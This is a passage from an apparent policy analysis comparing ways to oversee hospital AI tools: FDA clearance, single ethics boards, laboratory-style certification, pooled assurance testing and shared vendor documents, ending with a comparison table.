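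Evidence that cleared devices help patients is much rarer than evidence that they are accurate. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or disability. The method relied partly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it could miss trials that companies or hospitals started later. Some devices, such as those that measure a heart chamber, may not need a survival trial. Even if ten times as many devices had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, they would make up about 2% of the total.

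A link between weaker testing and recalls is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences between devices, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) used a different model and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

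Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This could mean that the FDA's review misses faults that show up quickly in use, or that companies find and fix software faults sooner than hardware faults.

### What the FDA learns afterwards

Once a device is on the market, the FDA learns of problems mainly through MAUDE, a database of reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual clinicians and patients don't have to report anything. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports on all kinds of devices. According to Price, nearly a third arrive late, most of those by more than six months.

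The database holds very little on AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* covers 943 reports, many with important details missing. Price notes that 98% of them concerned five devices, which leaves about 19 reports for all the other AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Those other devices may have caused very little harm, but it is more likely that hardly anyone recognized or reported the problems.

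The database also collects reports of events, so it can miss a gradual loss of accuracy. If an alert slowly began to miss more cases in older patients, there might be no single incident to report. Most of the reports on AI devices concern technical faults, but problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. A national regulator is badly placed to see those problems. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including drift.

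The FDA's central approval is good evidence that a company went through a defined process and made a claim the agency accepted. It is weaker evidence that the tool is accurate, and usually no evidence that it benefits patients.

### What waiting costs

People who favor lighter rules argue that paperwork delays patients' access to good tools. ONC and critics of the Coalition for Health AI made similar arguments about the burden on developers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that rules covering a product's whole life raise the cost of entering the market and concentrate it in fewer companies. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies, which supports its argument.

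Suppose 70% of tools are sound and every tool becomes obsolete after three years. A sound tool does *B* of good each year, and an unsound one does *H* of harm. A perfect central test that delays every tool by six months loses 0.7 × 0.5 × *B* = 0.35*B* of good per tool on average, and prevents 0.3 × 3 × *H* = 0.9*H* of harm. The test is worth the delay if *H* is more than about 0.4 times *B*.

If the test takes two years instead, *H* must be more than about 1.6 times *B*. If the test takes six months but hospitals would have noticed and removed the unsound tools after a year anyway, *H* must be more than about 1.2 times *B*.

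The case for lighter rules therefore depends on detecting bad tools quickly after launch. Detection is slow for a tool such as a sepsis alert. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the outside test that exposed its flaws came out in 2021. A hospital may need more than a year of alerts both before and after a change to detect a moderate drop in accuracy. The case for lighter rules is much stronger for a scheduling tool whose errors annoy staff the same day, and a central test would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

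Disclosure differs from testing here, because a company that has already tested its product can publish the results without delaying it.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

Research ethics is the nearest thing to an experiment because it has moved from local to central review. Since January 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, has required most of the multisite studies it funds to use a single ethics board. A similar rule for most other federally funded research, with rare exceptions, took effect on January 20, 2020, according to NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*.

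Single review made hospitals more consistent by design, because all sites now work from the same approved protocol and consent documents. They no longer get different consent procedures, as they did in the ventilation trial. Two central boards could still disagree about a study, but nobody would find out because only one reviews it. Single review removes the disagreements that researchers used to measure, but this doesn't show that the remaining decision is right.

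Before the policy took effect, SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, pointed out that some differences between sites are "arbitrary" and others "principled". A single board removes both kinds. The committee supported voluntary use of single boards and asked for a careful evaluation of their supposed benefits.

CTTI, a partnership founded by Duke and the FDA, did not publish its plan for that evaluation, *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019), until more than a year and a half after the policy began. The federal rule then took effect weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted research, so a comparison of review times before and after 2020 would be hard to interpret.

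Much of the evidence on single-board review comes from asking people who use it. *Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs* surveyed researchers and staff on NIH-funded studies, and more than 84% agreed that multisite trials benefit from a single board. Only about 45% of those who had used one found it more cost-effective than separate reviews. The share was 53% among people who had used a single board for more than ten studies and 41% among those who had used one for ten or fewer. Experience may make the process cheaper, or people who find it cheap may use it more.

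CTTI also interviewed 34 people about single review of FDA-regulated research. According to *Single IRB Concerns Include IT Limitations, Process Variations*, they named consistency, speed and simplicity as benefits but complained of delays, poor communication and uncertainty at local institutions. One source of delay is the agreement each hospital must sign before it can rely on another institution's board, so a central decision saves little time if lawyers at 40 hospitals have to negotiate first.

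It is hard to tell how the policy has affected review times. At the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, median review times rose between 2023 and 2024, from 55 to 59 days for full-board review and from 42 to 62 days for expedited review, according to Mount Sinai's *IRB 2024 Annual Dashboard*. Four years after the federal rule, single review had not obviously freed up the board's time, though its remaining studies may have been harder or it may have lost staff. GAO's figures from commercial boards suggest that specialist reviewers can be much faster, but not that they are better.

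Researchers also have some choice of reviewer, since applicants for NIH money name the board they plan to use. This gives boards that want more work a reason to please them. Outsiders can't easily check whether boards do this, because the largest commercial boards declined to take part in Klitzman's study.

A similar rule for sepsis alerts would end the duplication, but it would fix less than it does in research, because each hospital would still choose its own settings after a central review. In research, the ethics board approves a protocol that sets out what every site will do.

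### The laboratory model

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) combine central rules with local checks for laboratories that test patient samples. The federal agency that runs Medicare oversees these laboratories. *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman, Reece and Weissman, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI that advises clinicians. Herman directs a hospital laboratory that works under CLIA, so he knows the rules well and may be inclined to favor them.

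Laboratories need federal certification, with requirements that depend on the complexity of their tests and the risk of harm. People can take a pregnancy test at home, but a test for a heart attack needs much closer oversight wherever a laboratory runs it. Each laboratory has a director who is accountable for the results, according to an account of the proposal by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

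This part would carry over to AI fairly well. A small hospital could hold a certificate for low-risk tools only, and one director could serve several small hospitals. A small laboratory can send blood samples to a bigger one for harder tests. A hospital has to run its sepsis alert on its own patients, but it could send the alert's scores and the patients' outcomes to a certified center for checking.

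Laboratories must also check a new test before they use it on patients, and then keep checking it. The laboratory medicine association ADLM lists daily quality control, proficiency testing and tracking trends. In daily quality control, staff run a sample with a known result to check that the equipment is still accurate. A hospital could do the same with stored patient records. If the alert scored the same 20 records differently on Tuesday than on Monday, somebody had changed something. An AI scribe would take more work to check, because a person has to read a changed note to judge whether it is worse.

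In proficiency testing, an outside organization sends the same samples to many laboratories, which analyze them without knowing the answers. The organization then compares the results. For AI, it could send 100 hospitals the same records of 300 sepsis patients and many patients without sepsis. If the alert caught about 80% of the cases at 97 hospitals but 55% at the other three, the cause would most likely be how those three had installed it, since the patients and the software would be the same. One might have entered a blood test in the wrong units, for example.

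This test would work only if the records went through each hospital's own system, as the blood sample goes through the laboratory's own machine. Even then, it would miss problems that come from the hospital's patients or from slow blood counts at night. The organization would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could train their models on them. It would also need an agreed right answer for each case, which is harder to set for sepsis, because it has several official definitions, than for blood sugar, which has a reference value.

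Scans are easier. Sending the same 200 chest X-rays to every hospital would be close to what laboratories already do.

The comparison with laboratory regulation is weakest after the result comes out. In CDC's *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Report*, a federal advisory group said it would be difficult for the laboratory rules to cover clinical interpretation and follow-up. A laboratory has largely done its job when it reports the right number, but a sepsis alert helps only if a nurse responds to it. An inspector who checked only the alert's scores would miss that response.

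Certified local review would not replace the FDA either. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI* describes FDA review and laboratory oversight as complementary. The college's standards require laboratories to verify the performance of new tests, including AI, before using them on patients. The college accredits laboratories itself and would presumably have a role in any system of certified local review.

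Herman and colleagues don't settle who would pay, and they expect companies that sell record systems to object. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, also favor regulating the organization that uses the AI. The Joint Commission's voluntary certification is a step in that direction, but it doesn't include the shared test cases.

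### Pooled tests and shared documents

Hospitals could share the expensive part of a review and still decide for themselves whether to approve a tool. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test tools before launch and keep checking them in different settings. Palmieri and colleagues think this could have filled the gap the federal government left. The network never opened, partly because of a dispute over who would control it.

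The dispute didn't settle whether such laboratories would work, and much would depend on who paid them. If vendors paid and could choose their laboratory, a vendor that failed at one could try another, as research sponsors can with ethics boards. If 100 hospitals each paid $10,000 a year, the laboratory would have $1 million a year and would answer to the hospitals. But a hospital that hadn't paid could use the results as soon as they were public, and many would therefore wait for others to pay. Public money would solve that problem but would make the laboratory depend on the government of the day.

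Some community clinics already pool review on a smaller scale. OCHIN, a nonprofit that supplies their record systems, vets AI products for its members and connects the products to their records, according to Price. A clinic with ten staff gets a shorter list of products that more expert reviewers have examined, but it still has to find out whether a product works for its own patients.

Shared formularies, which spare hospitals from each reviewing the same drug, have a longer record. Cleveland Clinic lets its regional hospitals tighten a central drug decision but not loosen it. This rule wouldn't transfer easily to a sepsis alert. Restricting a drug to fewer doctors is usually the cautious choice, but raising an alert's threshold reduces false alarms and misses more cases of sepsis, so neither raising nor lowering it is the cautious choice. Hospitals would probably adjust the settings anyway,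 as some VA hospitals did with the national drug criteria, so a shared review should report results at several thresholds.

Public agencies have shared mostly paperwork. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet saves each agency from writing its own questions and lets a vendor answer once. But if hundreds of agencies read the same misleading answer, they are likely to make the same mistake. Agencies could add a page with what other buyers measured, such as the results of San Antonio's pilots. The page would cost little and would be the only part of the document that the vendor had not written.

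### The designs compared

The table rates each design on the four tests for local review. E marks a rating based on evidence about that design, and A marks one based on argument or on experience with something similar.

| Design | Consistency | Outside influence | Capacity | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local approval | Poor among ethics boards and drug committees (E); probably poor for AI (A) | Sellers supply much of the information (E) | Very uneven; independent hospitals test least (E) | Outsiders usually have to ask for the records (E) |
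| FDA clearance | One decision per product (E) | The maker supplies the evidence (E) | High volume, but few trials of patient outcomes (E) | Public summaries with large gaps; few reports after clearance (E) |
| One board for all sites, as in research ethics | Same terms at every site (E); unknown between boards (A) | Applicants can choose the board (E) | Users mostly favorable; mixed on speed and cost (E) | Many boards refused to let researchers study them (E) |
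| Certified local review, as in laboratories | Shared cases would expose faulty installations (A) | Inspectors would not depend on the seller (A) | Small hospitals would need to share experts (A) | Test scores and inspections would leave a record (A) |
| Assurance laboratories | One test result, many decisions (A) | Depends on who pays (A) | Far more cases than one hospital has (A) | Good only if they publish failures (A) |
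| Shared vendor documents | Same questions, uneven answers (E) | Vendors write the answers (E) | Saves paperwork but tests nothing (E) | One standard file, checked mainly for completeness (E) |

The designs that look best in theory are untested on hospital AI, so their advantages may shrink in practice, as those of single review did. An inexpensive trial could test the main claim for pooled testing by sending 40 AI committees a vendor's file with a planted flaw and giving 20 of them an independent test report as well. If the report cut false approvals from 60% to 20%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
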